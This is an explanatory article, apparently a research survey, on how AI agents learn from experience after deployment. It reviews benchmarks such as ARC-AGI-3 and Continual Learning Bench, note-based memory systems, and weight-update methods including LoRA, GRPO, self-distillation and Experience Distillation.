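Keeping a record of past moves helps only if some of those moves were informative. The simplest version of this problem is a choice between two slot machines. Suppose that machine A has paid out on 6 of 10 plays and machine B has failed on its only play, with 100 plays left. An agent that always picks the machine with the better record will never return to B. But a machine that pays out 80% of the time still fails on its first play one time in five. If B is such a machine, an agent that stays with A will win about 20 fewer times on average. Playing B ten more times would give up only about 6 wins, even if B never paid out. A good player tests B again because there is so little evidence about it.

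A frozen model can do this if training has given it a procedure that accounts for uncertainty, as it did for the small recurrent network mentioned earlier. ARC-AGI-3 is much harder because the player doesn't have a list of options with known prizes. A key that does nothing in one position may be essential in another, and the player must also work out the goal.

The first agents to make progress on the games relied heavily on trial and error. In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, the winning entry used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and searched widely for a winning sequence. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. When the full benchmark came out, *ARC-AGI-3* attributed the gap between models and humans partly to weaknesses in exploring, revising hypotheses and planning under uncertainty. ARC Prize expected the gap to last, and thought that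 even a model that solved a game might need far more moves than a person.

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes an almost binary pattern, in which leading models generally play a game about as efficiently as a person once they understand how it works. The move count includes moves made while working out the rules, so Astra can't have achieved this result by trying everything until something worked.

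Astra's notes give some idea of what it did instead. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they affected one another, and the order of moves it planned. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one for guards that moved along patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is learning by experiment in a fairly full sense, because the agent states a rule precisely enough that a test could show it to be wrong, and then tests it. The result with code reflects the model and its tools together, whereas the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

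### Finding laws in data and by experiment

A model can fail a game because it explores badly or because it draws the wrong conclusion from what it finds. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a context-learning benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, tests only how well models draw conclusions. It gives a model material that is very unlikely to have appeared in its training, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and sets tasks that depend on it. The one model tested without the material solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so almost any success reflects use of the material. Each of the 1,899 tasks has a checklist, with 16.6 items on average, and a model solves the task only if another model judges that its answer passes every item.

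In February 2026, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. They did worst on "empirical discovery and simulation", a group of 199 tasks in which the model must find patterns in data or reason about a simulated system. One context contains measurements of electrons spiralling through a magnetic field. The models solved 11.8% of the tasks in this group on average, and GPT-5.1 solved 18.1%. GPT-5.1 did better on experimental data (31.1%) than on observational records (16.8%).

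Because scoring is all-or-nothing, a model can score low even when its answers are mostly right. If a model passed each checklist item with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it would pass all 16.6 items on the average checklist only about 17% of the time, which matches the overall average score. Real errors are not independent, so this is only an illustration. All-or-nothing scoring also doesn't explain why discovery tasks were harder, because their checklists were shorter than average, at 13.7 items.

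Some failures also had little to do with learning. Among the tasks that GPT-5.1 failed, 35.3% involved a formatting error. But 55.3% involved ignoring something in the context and 61.5% involved misusing it (one answer can have several faults). *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traces 95.5% of the detailed requirements it examines to the task or its context. Twelve methods for handling the context improved only slightly on giving the model the whole text. Here, unlike in ARC-AGI-3, most of the difficulty seems to have been in using information the model already had. It is uncertain how far this still holds, because the scores are from February and developers have since replaced most of these models.

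The context-learning benchmark supplies the data, but NewtonBench, which Tianshi Zheng and colleagues presented in 2026, requires the agent to decide what to measure, as a scientist must. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), NewtonBench has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, and each hides an altered version of a real law, so remembering the textbook isn't enough. The agent must recover the equation from the experiments it chooses. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) reports that each area has 27 tasks, which combine three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of complexity in the surrounding system.

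An invented example shows what choosing well involves. Suppose that a force measures 8 at a distance of 1, and 1 at a distance of 2. Two laws fit both measurements exactly:

- *F* = 8/*r*³, a steeper relative of Newton's law of gravity;
- *F* = 64 × 8^(−*r*), an exponential decay.

Repeating either measurement cannot distinguish the two laws. At a distance of 1.5, the first law predicts 2.37 and the second 2.83, which an imprecise instrument may not tell apart. Measuring at a distance of 3, where they predict 0.30 and 0.125, is far more informative, but an agent will recognize this only if it has thought of both laws and compared their predictions. An agent that stops after two measurements because its first equation fits has drawn a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support.

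NewtonBench limits the number of queries, so such choices matter. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) explains that a model judges whether the submitted law matches the true one, ignoring algebraic rearrangement and the values of constants. A second measure is how accurately the law predicts new cases. A wrong law can still predict well over a limited range, as the exponential above would between distances of 1 and 2.

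These tasks are still more controlled than real research. The agent knows from the start which variables matter, and *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* runs the tasks without measurement noise. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) removes some of this help by putting the agent in a simulated room with a few objects. One room follows ordinary physics, and each of 14 others differs by a single law. The agent has to notice what is unusual, and the ordinary room can show whether it reports discoveries when there are none.

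### Learning or prior skill?

Rising scores on ARC-AGI-3 may partly reflect training on similar games before a model's release. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility about Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the benchmark's format became public. Anthropic could have used reinforcement learning on similar puzzles to reward exploration, rule discovery and self-correction. The company hasn't explained the improvement, and ARC Prize attributes it to stronger logical reasoning.

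Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games he built. Its score was statistically level with those of Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and it improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle based on common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it can't have learned them by playing that game. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning considers these results consistent with training on games of the same kind, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

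The foundation had seen something similar with its older puzzles. While reasoning about a grid of numbers, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The foundation therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately different from the public ones, which makes it harder to succeed by training on games that resemble the public ones. This protects better against memorised solutions than against general practice at puzzle games. Such practice would not really be cheating, because a model that has learned from thousands of games how to explore the next one has acquired a useful skill. But an engineer who wants to use the model on unfamiliar laboratory equipment needs to know how far that skill extends.

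Comparing a model's improvement within each game with that of a run whose memory is wiped before every level would help separate learning from prior skill. The Standard and Provider Adapter runs come close to this comparison, but even the Standard harness lets the model keep notes. The foundation's human tests also compare the fewest moves a game requires once its rules are known with the fewest that first-time players needed. The difference is roughly the number of moves it takes to discover the rules. A model that consistently needed almost no extra moves would probably have known the rules already.

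None of these tests can show whether learning lasts beyond the episode. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and goals, and the designers intended each to take a person no more than about 20 minutes. An agent could score 100% without carrying anything it learned from one game to the next. Letting it keep notes between games might not change its score, because the designers made the games very different from one another.

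## Learning across a series of tasks

Agents often face a series of related tasks, such as one bug after another in the same codebase or many questions about the same database. An agent could save time on later tasks by using what it learned on earlier ones. ARC-AGI-3 can't test this, but other benchmarks give agents related tasks in sequence and measure whether they do better on the later ones. With a frozen model, any improvement depends on the software that carries experience from one task to the next.

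### Ways to carry experience forward

Suppose an agent is first asked how many verified purchases of electronics an unfamiliar database contains. After several queries, it finds that the table g2_reviews holds the electronics reviews and that a 1 in the column vrf marks a verified purchase. It answers 18,743. It is then asked for the average rating of the same purchases.

The simplest method is full history, in which the software adds the new question to everything that came before, including the failed queries. The model can look up the query that worked and adapt it. Nothing is lost until the context is full, but every task makes the context longer and the useful lines harder to find.

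A notepad keeps the context short. The model updates a page of notes at every step, and the software puts the page at the start of the next step. The model therefore has to guess what it will need later. If it writes down only the answer, 18,743, it will have to find the column again.

Mem0, a widely used memory system, automates the note-taking. After each step, it extracts short statements from the conversation, such as that vrf = 1 means a verified purchase, and stores them. Before the next step, it retrieves the statements closest in meaning to the current situation and adds only those to the context. The store can hold far more than the context, but the agent can't use a statement that the search misses.

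Other methods store lessons instead of facts. In Reflexion, an early example from 2023 designed for repeated attempts at one task, an agent that fails writes a comment on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. *CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, extended the idea to tasks that vary in ScienceWorld, a simulated world with tasks such as growing a plant. The CLIN agent beat Reflexion by 23 points on repeated attempts, and lessons from earlier tasks raised its score on new ones by 13 points before it had practised them.

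ACE (agentic context engineering) collects such lessons in a growing playbook. After each task, the model reviews what happened and adds or changes individual entries rather than rewriting the whole playbook, because repeated rewriting tends to lose detail.

These methods differ mainly in when they discard information. Full history keeps everything until the model has seen the next question. The other methods choose what to keep before then, which saves space but requires predicting what the agent will need.

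### Continual Learning Bench

To compare such methods, Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench from six series of tasks. A series has to meet three criteria:

- headroom: systems start well below the maximum score;
- shared structure: the tasks have something in common that a model could not know from training;
- a way to learn: earlier tasks produce feedback that reveals this structure.

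Two or three specialists also reviewed each series for realism and for knowledge worth carrying over.

| Domain | Tasks in the series | What experience can teach | What the score rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 19 bugs in two Python projects | where the code and tests are | fixing the bug in few steps |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans of one frequency band | which channels exist, including silent ones | an accurate channel map |
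| Disease studies | 20 datasets from five studies of a fictional disease | which traits affect survival | accurate survival estimates for 36 patient groups |
| Database questions | 40 questions | tables, units and codes | correct answers after few queries |
| Poker | 120 hands against three types of opponent | how each opponent bets | winnings |
| Sales forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture retailer | growth rates and the effect of prices | accurate forecasts |

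Several series include concept drift. In the database series, a migration after question 20 adds a column with updated electronics prices but keeps the old price column. It also renames one table and splits a date column in two. Using the old table name causes an error, which alerts the agent, but a query on the old price column still runs and returns an outdated answer. The agent may notice that change only when its answer scores zero.

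Asawa and colleagues ran most systems through each series five times, reshuffling the tasks where their order could be changed, and ran the stateless baseline once. The next table lists the results by normalised gain. The score column also has a maximum of 100%, but its zero is GPT-5.4's stateless score, so every system is measured from the same starting point. The cost is for one run through all six series.

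| Method | Model | Normalised gain | Gain on leaderboard | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | 22.3% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | 19.0% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | 15.1% | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 10.2% | $49.6 |
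| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 15.5% | 8.0% | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 12.0% | 6.6% | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | 8.1% | −0.2% | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | 4.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | 8.0% | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 3.6% | −5.6% | $15.2 |

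Claude Code and Codex are agent programs from Anthropic and OpenAI that keep one conversation going and compact it when it grows too long.

Every system had a positive average gain, so frozen models can improve over a series of tasks. Some of the clearest learning was in sales forecasting, where Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad averaged 0.84, compared with 0.36 when its memory was wiped. In the database series, Claude Code's average rose from 0.21 to 0.55. By contrast, no system found the pattern that links the disease studies, although the specialists had judged it learnable.

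The best system achieved about a quarter of the improvement that the scale allows, but even an ideal learner could not reach 100%. A perfect database score would require answering all 40 questions, including the first, without any exploratory queries. In the radio series, the score counts all 13 channels from the first scan, although eight of them hardly transmit until later. Human scores would be a better basis for comparison than 100%, and the benchmark's team is still collecting them.

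### Is the plain history really better?

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. The comparison with ACE supports this, since with the same model ACE achieved less than half the gain of full history and cost more than three times as much. But Mem0 with GPT-5.4 achieved practically the same gain as full history at the same cost.

Averages hide large differences between the series. In the database series, Mem0 gained 12.9 points in total over the 40 questions and full history gained 8.3. In the radio series, Mem0 gained 14.0 points and full history gained 26.4. A database question usually needs only a few stored facts, so search is a good fit. A radio report needs every channel the agent has ever detected, and Mem0 could easily leave some out because it retrieved ten statements at a time. Asawa and colleagues did not test this explanation.

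Notes can also hurt performance. At poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the game's unit of stakes) with its memory wiped but only 115 with a notepad. GPT-5.4 with a notepad did so badly on the disease studies that this series lowered its average gain across all six series from about 16% to 8%. With its full history, GPT-5.4 lost almost nothing on the disease studies. An agent with the full record can recheck the evidence behind a mistaken conclusion, whereas a notepad may preserve only the conclusion.

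The ranking near the top is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is ±5.9 points for Mem0 and ±9.1 for full history with GPT-5.4. These intervals are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the stateless score, which comes from a single run. With its memory wiped, GPT-5.4 won 81 big blinds at poker in the notepad software and 142 in ACE. Some of that difference may come from the software's instructions, but some is probably luck, which directly affects the gain.

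On the public leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain, most gains are within three points of the paper's, but the gain for the notepad with GPT-5.4 is 15.6%, compared with 7.8% in the paper. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still ranked only these twelve systems, and none of their models was newer than April. We therefore can't use it to judge how well GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 learns across tasks.

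None of the twelve systems updates its weights, so the results cannot show whether weight updates would work better than notes. The series are also short, with at most 120 tasks, while an agent in a company might handle thousands. Short series favor keeping the full history, because a long enough series would overflow any context window.

### Stability and plasticity

Two systems can have the same gain for different reasons. One may carry useful knowledge into changed conditions, while the other starts almost from nothing after each change and learns again quickly. Asawa and colleagues separate the two by dividing each series into stretches with constant conditions, such as the questions before and after the database migration. On the first task of a new stretch, the agent has only older experience to rely on. Later tasks in the stretch also allow it to use what it has just learned. For a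 series of *N* tasks,

stability = (total gain on the first tasks of all stretches ÷ *N*) ÷ headroom,

plasticity = (total gain on all other tasks ÷ *N*) ÷ headroom,

where the headroom is the maximum score minus the average stateless score. The two terms add up to the normalised gain.

Suppose the headroom in the database series is 0.8. An agent gains nothing on question 1, loses 0.2 on question 21 by relying on an outdated note, and gains 0.4 on each of the other 38 questions. Its stability is −0.2 ÷ 40 ÷ 0.8, or about −0.006, and its plasticity is 38 × 0.4 ÷ 40 ÷ 0.8 = 0.475. Even if the agent gained the full 0.8 on question 21, its stability would be only 0.025, because only one question in the series tests what survived the migration. A stability near zero is therefore weak evidence of forgetting, and comparing the stability of different systems on the same series is more informative.

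By this measure, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system, though it adapted less well to new information. Full history and Claude Code adapted best. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with full history, showed almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

Asawa and colleagues' examples of failures show agents changing their minds both too slowly and too readily. In the database series, a common mistake was to form a wrong belief early and keep it, even after wrong answers scored zero. In sales forecasting, after a score of 0.945, one agent decided that it had overestimated demand in New York and predicted flat sales of about 228 king-size bed frames a year. When the next score was 0.936, it predicted instead that sales would rise from 321 to 580 over five years. Each score summarised 75 forecasts, so the drop of 0.009 gave hardly any information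 about bed frames, but the agent gave it more weight than years of sales data.

A third agent had the right evidence but did not use it. In the fifteenth disease dataset, 28 of the 36 patient groups depended on traits, such as family history, that earlier studies had recorded but this dataset had not. The agent decided that these groups belonged to some other study and gave all 28 the same survival estimates, which earned it almost no points.

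### What the tasks need to have in common

The order and choice of tasks can determine whether a memory system appears to work. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task series in coding, online research and language reasoning. The controlled series was arranged so that partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks could be reused in later ones. In the "naive" series, such reuse was not guaranteed.

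The memory designs performed almost alike on the naive series but differed clearly in plasticity on the controlled series. Two memory systems may therefore perform equally well only because the tasks contain nothing for either to reuse. Shu and colleagues often found that memory brought only small gains on naive series and on separate test tasks, and it sometimes made the results worse. An operator who doesn't know whether next week's tasks will resemble this week's has reason to worry that memory could make results worse.

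One cause of such harm is a lesson that is right for one kind of task and wrong for another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) addresses this in code repair by testing each proposed lesson, storing it under the type of task it came from, and retrieving it only for tasks of that type. In 27 series of tasks with the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, average performance was 0.063 higher than with a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than with a memory that was never updated, which implies that the shared memory did slightly worse than no updates. Its lessons were useful, but the agent also applied them to tasks they were wrong for.

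Longer series are starting to appear. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 linked tasks in each of five domains, ordered by increasing difficulty. Agents generally did better when they worked through the tasks in sequence, but the improvement varied widely between models and domains.

### Learning from a verdict alone

Continual Learning Bench often gives agents a detailed score or an error message, but in ordinary work an agent may learn only whether the customer was satisfied. Tablan and colleagues tested this situation in the banking experiment described earlier, with 97 simulated requests in four rounds.

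During a conversation, the agent could search its stored notes but not add to them, so it couldn't save a confident mistake before learning the outcome. Afterwards, it learned whether it had succeeded and wrote one rule matching a situation to an action. The rule recorded what had worked after a success, but could record only what to avoid after a failure, because knowing that one course of action was wrong didn't reveal the right one. In a second version of the experiment, the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

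The table shows the average share of conversations that succeeded. For the last column, Tablan and colleagues gave each model the finished notes that the other model had built from corrections.

| Model | No memory | Verdict only | With corrections | Other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

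The verdict mainly helped the agent repeat its successes. With verdicts, if Mistral Large solved a request in one round, it had an 88% chance of solving it again in the next. The verdict helped much less with requests that had been too hard. Of the 84 requests that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved 5 with verdicts and 22 with corrections. With corrections, however, it repeated only 65% of its successes, perhaps because they included more difficult requests.

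Each model benefited from the other's notes, and the weaker model gained more. Mistral Large did better with Sonnet 5's notes partly because it had the complete set from the start, while its own notes began empty. But even in its last round with its own notes and corrections, it solved only 23 of the 97 requests (24%), compared with 29% using Sonnet 5's notes. Plain-language notes can therefore give one model what another has learned. This is harder with weight updates, because an adapter normally fits only the model it was trained for.

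However, the notes often contained rules drawn from verified solutions to the same requests that the second model then attempted. The transfer shows that another model can understand and apply the rules, but not that they help with new kinds of request. The first round suggests that they don't help much. By the later requests in that round, the notes already held rules from most of the earlier ones, yet Mistral Large solved only 5 requests with verdicts and 9 with corrections, compared with 6 without memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because the requests are largely independent, each depending on its own rule. They ran each condition only once, and the verdicts were always correct, whereas real customers' verdicts would sometimes be wrong.

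### Do stronger models use memory better?

In the banking experiment, the stronger model had the higher normalised gain. With corrections, Mistral Large gained 10.6 of a possible 93.6 points (11%), and Sonnet 5 gained 14.9 of a possible 75.2 (20%).

Continual Learning Bench found the opposite. With full history, Claude Opus 4.7 had a lower normalised gain than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 (19.5% against 25.4%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a much lower one than Gemini 3 Flash (6.2% against 16.4%). But a model's general reputation may be a poor guide to its strength on these tasks, since Sonnet 4.6 won twice as much at poker as Opus 4.7 when memory was wiped.

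Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested newer models on small machine-learning research projects. Each agent had 30 minutes per project to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution. The projects came in series of three to five. Projects in a series shared some structure, such as the same data with a different quantity to predict. One copy of the agent kept its conversation and files throughout the series, and the other started afresh on each project.

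Each agent was scored on the quality of its final solution and on the average, over the whole 30 minutes, of its best score so far. The average rewards agents that find good solutions sooner. An agent that goes from 0 to 80 points at 6 minutes and never improves further averages 64, while one that makes the same jump at 15 minutes averages 40.

| Model | Final score when starting afresh | Change in final score with experience | Change in average over time |
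|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |

Experience made all five agents faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better solutions. Agents with experience led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the allotted time, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. When Qin and colleagues discounted the head start from an earlier or better first solution, no agent kept an advantage. Experience gave the agents a better starting point, often code they could adapt, but didn't make them better at the research that followed.

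The two strongest models had less room to improve, and noise in the data keeps even a perfect solution below 100 points. Their small losses therefore don't prove that they use memory badly, but do show that experience can help a stronger model less when it can work out the same things within half an hour. Experience might help more on projects where each experiment takes a day. Qin and colleagues compared most systems only once per project, so differences of a point or less mean little.

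In another test, each session started afresh, with only summary cards that the agent had written about earlier experiments. Some agents received cards from related projects and others from unrelated ones. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds improved the final result by similar amounts compared with having no cards. Some of the benefit of memory may therefore come from general advice about how to run a project, or from being prompted to think about method, rather than from specific findings. Very specific cards sometimes did harm, such as by leading Sonnet 4.6 to stay with a weaker type of forecasting model.

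Jung, Salekin and colleagues at Apple (2026) also found in *SCLATE* that models differ greatly in how they use the same memory software, and that no memory system was best for all of them.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 series of five professional assignments, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. Claude Code with Opus 5 led the 17 systems tested, passing 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completing 23.3% of the series. Because one failure forfeits the rest of the series, a system that learned nothing and had about a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would have similar results, so these low scores are not clear evidence of poor learning. Allowing a second attempt after feedback raised the median system's pass rate by 5.3 percentage points, but this gain measures how well agents correct their work, not how much they carry over to later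 assignments.

Anthropic makes the strongest claims that newer models use memory better. It says that file-based memory, in which the model reads and writes its own files, helped Claude Fable 5 three times more than it helped Opus 4.8 in the card game Slay the Spire. An Anthropic employee's database test reportedly found that Fable 5 also verified its notes better. Better checking would address the tendency Asawa and colleagues observed in older models to keep early wrong beliefs. But both results come from the company's tests of its own product, and a ratio of three could mean a large or small improvement, depending on how much memory helped Opus 4.8. Running Fable 5 on Continual Learning Bench, with and without its memory, would allow a direct comparison with the older models.

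## Changing the weights after deployment

The alternative to keeping experience in notes is to use it to update the weights. Most methods keep the transformer architecture and continue training with the kind of gradient steps that developers use before release. The main difficulty is that each step can damage what the model learned in earlier steps.

### How an update overwrites old abilities

The small linear model from the theory section shows the damage. Its prediction is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and with the weights (2, 3) it correctly gives 5 for the input (1, 1). In a new example, (1, 0) should give 4, but the model predicts 2. One gradient step of size 1 changes the weights to (4, 3) and fixes this error, but the model then predicts 7 for (1, 1) instead of the correct 5.

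The weights (4, 1) would have fitted both examples. But the gradient depended only on the error on the new example, and the outputs for both examples depend on *w*₁. In a language model, each weight affects a vast number of outputs, so training on one subject can disturb many others. Chen and colleagues call this "collision" and group the traditional remedies into three families.

Replay mixes old examples into the new training. In the linear model, repeated small steps on both examples lead to (4, 1), where both predictions are right. This is the most direct remedy, but it requires storing the old data, which may be private. People who download an open model rarely have the text it was trained on.

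Regularisation adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to old tasks. If moving away from (2, 3) is penalised as heavily as an equal error on the new example, training stops at (3, 3). The model then predicts 3 instead of 4 on the new example and 6 instead of 5 on the old one. This method needs no stored data, but the model learns less of the new material and still loses some of the old.

Isolation puts new knowledge in separate weights, and LoRA adapters are the usual way to do it in language models. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes it and trains two thin matrices, one with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and the other with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same shape as the original matrix, and the network adds it to the original. Training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as the original matrix holds.

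Training an adapter takes fewer computing resources than updating all the weights and is easy to undo, but the model can still forget while the adapter is switched on. In the linear model, an adapter that adds (2, 0) to the frozen weights produces the same wrong answer of 7 for the old input. Switching it off restores the correct answer of 5 but loses what the model learned from the new example. With many adapters, the system must also choose one for each request, and training one adapter does little to improve tasks that use another.

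Sparse updates change only a few carefully chosen weights. If the linear model had a third weight that only the new input used, training could raise that weight from 0 to 2 without changing the old prediction. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. Their model had a memory layer, a large table of trainable entries, and each token used only a few of them. To teach the model new facts, they updated only the entries that the new text used much more than ordinary training text did.

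They then tested how well the model still answered Natural Questions, an older set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts and by 71% after LoRA training. With sparse updates it fell by only 11%, although the model learned the new facts about equally well. The LoRA result confirms that training few numbers is not enough to prevent forgetting if those numbers affect everything the model does. The experiment only covers separate facts in a small model, and a new way of debugging software might not fit into a few table entries as easily as a fact does. The method also needs a memory layer, which most released models lack.

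### Reinforcing successful attempts

Facts come with their answers, but an agent that tries to repair a program may learn only whether the repair worked. Reinforcement learning turns such outcomes into weight updates. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets credit for how far its reward exceeds the group's average:

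credit = reward − mean reward of the group.

If four attempts earn the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the credits are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Training makes the first and last attempts more probable and the other two less probable. (The original version also divides by the standard deviation, which would turn these credits into +1 and −1.)

Suppose the model chooses between two approaches with equal probability, and the two successful attempts used the first. One update of size 1 to the model's raw scores for the two approaches raises the probability of the first from 50% to 62%. Further groups would raise it more. Subtracting the mean also makes rare successes count for more. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets a credit of +0.875, while each failure gets −0.125.

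If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, each score equals the mean, so every credit is 0 and the weights do not change. GRPO can't use the information in four failed attempts, even if each failure was instructive. This matters most on hard tasks, where there is most to learn. Gou and colleagues' starting model solved only 31.9% of the 749 software tasks described earlier when given ten attempts at each. With groups of ten, about two thirds of the tasks would have left its weights unchanged.

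GRPO training on six text adventure games raised the average score from 18.5 to 29.9, but the average later fell to 26.0. In one of the games, Reverb, the model scored zero at both the start and the end.

GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same credit. If an agent makes twenty sensible decisions and one that causes the attempt to fail, the update discourages all of them. Identifying the decision that caused the failure requires comparing many attempts.

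### Teaching itself with feedback

An error message often shows what went wrong, and a model with the message in its context can usually do better on the next try. Self-distillation uses this ability to train the model. One copy of the model, the teacher, has helpful information in its context, such as the error message. Another copy, the student, doesn't have that information and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities.

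Hübotter and colleagues (2026) developed a version called SDPO in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. The student makes an attempt, and the teacher then evaluates it token by token with the feedback in its context. Suppose an agent queries a table called "reviews", and the database returns an error stating that this table doesn't exist but g2_reviews does. For the table name, the student might give "reviews" a probability of 90%, while the teacher gives it 5% and assigns a higher probability to g2_reviews. Their probabilities are similar for the rest of the query, so the update mainly changes the table name and has little effect on the other tokens.

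SDPO still works when every attempt fails, provided the feedback contains useful information. Hübotter and colleagues found that it reached higher accuracy with fewer attempts than methods that use only rewards on science questions, tool use and competitive programming.

A related method, SDFT, starts from demonstrations. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert's solution, let the student attempt the task in its own words, and trained the student towards what the teacher would have written at each point. Ordinary fine-tuning would make the student copy the expert's text. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, SDFT gave better results on the new tasks and caused substantially less forgetting, and one model could learn several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones. SDFT probably causes less forgetting because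 the student trains on text it already tends to produce, so the updates change its existing behaviour less.

Both methods depend on in-context learning, because the teacher is only the frozen model plus its context. If the teacher misinterprets the feedback, the student is trained on that mistake. For example, the sales-forecasting agent in Continual Learning Bench overreacted to a tiny drop in its score, and a student trained on its outputs would have learned to do the same.

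### Writing its own training material

How the new information is written also affects how much a model learns from it. A model trained on a single passage often learns to continue that passage without being able to answer questions about it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) presents SEAL, a method in which the model writes its own training material. Given a passage, the model might list its implications. It can also choose training settings, such as the learning rate. A short fine-tuning run then changes the weights.

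A second loop teaches the model to write better material. The model proposes several versions, and the software trains a separate copy of the model on each one and tests it. The model then trains on the versions that helped. Each test takes 30–45 seconds because it includes a training run.

In the main experiment, a model with 7 billion weights answered questions about passages that were no longer in its context. After training on the passages themselves, it scored 33.5%, hardly better than before. After training on material it had learned to write, it scored 47.0%. In a second experiment, on a small set of ARC puzzles chosen to be solvable with the right training, a model with 1 billion weights scored 72.5%, compared with 20% without the second loop.

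When Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to train a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. The second loop does not discourage this forgetting, because it rewards material only for helping with the current passage.

### Experience Distillation

SEAL learns from documents, while an agent's experience is a long record of commands, errors and second attempts. Experience Distillation, Gou and colleagues' method for moving what a model gains from such a record into its weights, has three steps:

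1. The agent attempts a task several times, and the software saves everything that happens.
2. A teacher copy of the model receives a condensed version of the whole record. The software takes it back to each point in the record and asks what it would do there now.
3. A student copy, which sees only the attempt up to that point, trains on the teacher's decisions.

So the teacher has hindsight. Its choice of the first command can use the later finding that the bug is in another file. The method never carries out the teacher's decisions, so it needs no new experiments, which matters when an experiment takes a day in a laboratory.

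The table compares the results with those of ordinary fine-tuning on the same records. The first column shows the share of tasks solved in one attempt, and the second shows an average game score out of 100.

| Method | 749 software tasks | Six text adventures |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the records | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| Records kept in context | 76.4% | 45.6 |

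Experience Distillation kept 65% of the gain from context on the software tasks and 93% on the games. Fine-tuning on the records produced almost no improvement, presumably because it trains the student to repeat the failed attempts along with the successful ones. PPO, a relative of GRPO that compares each outcome with a learned prediction, reached 17.7% on the software tasks after 9.6 times as many attempts.

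On the games, GRPO used 57 times as many attempts as Experience Distillation over its whole run, and about 30 times as many up to its best score, which came about halfway through. After distillation, the model averaged 43.8 on the games, the same as Claude Opus 4.5 playing without experience, so experience made up for the model's weaker starting ability on games it had practised.

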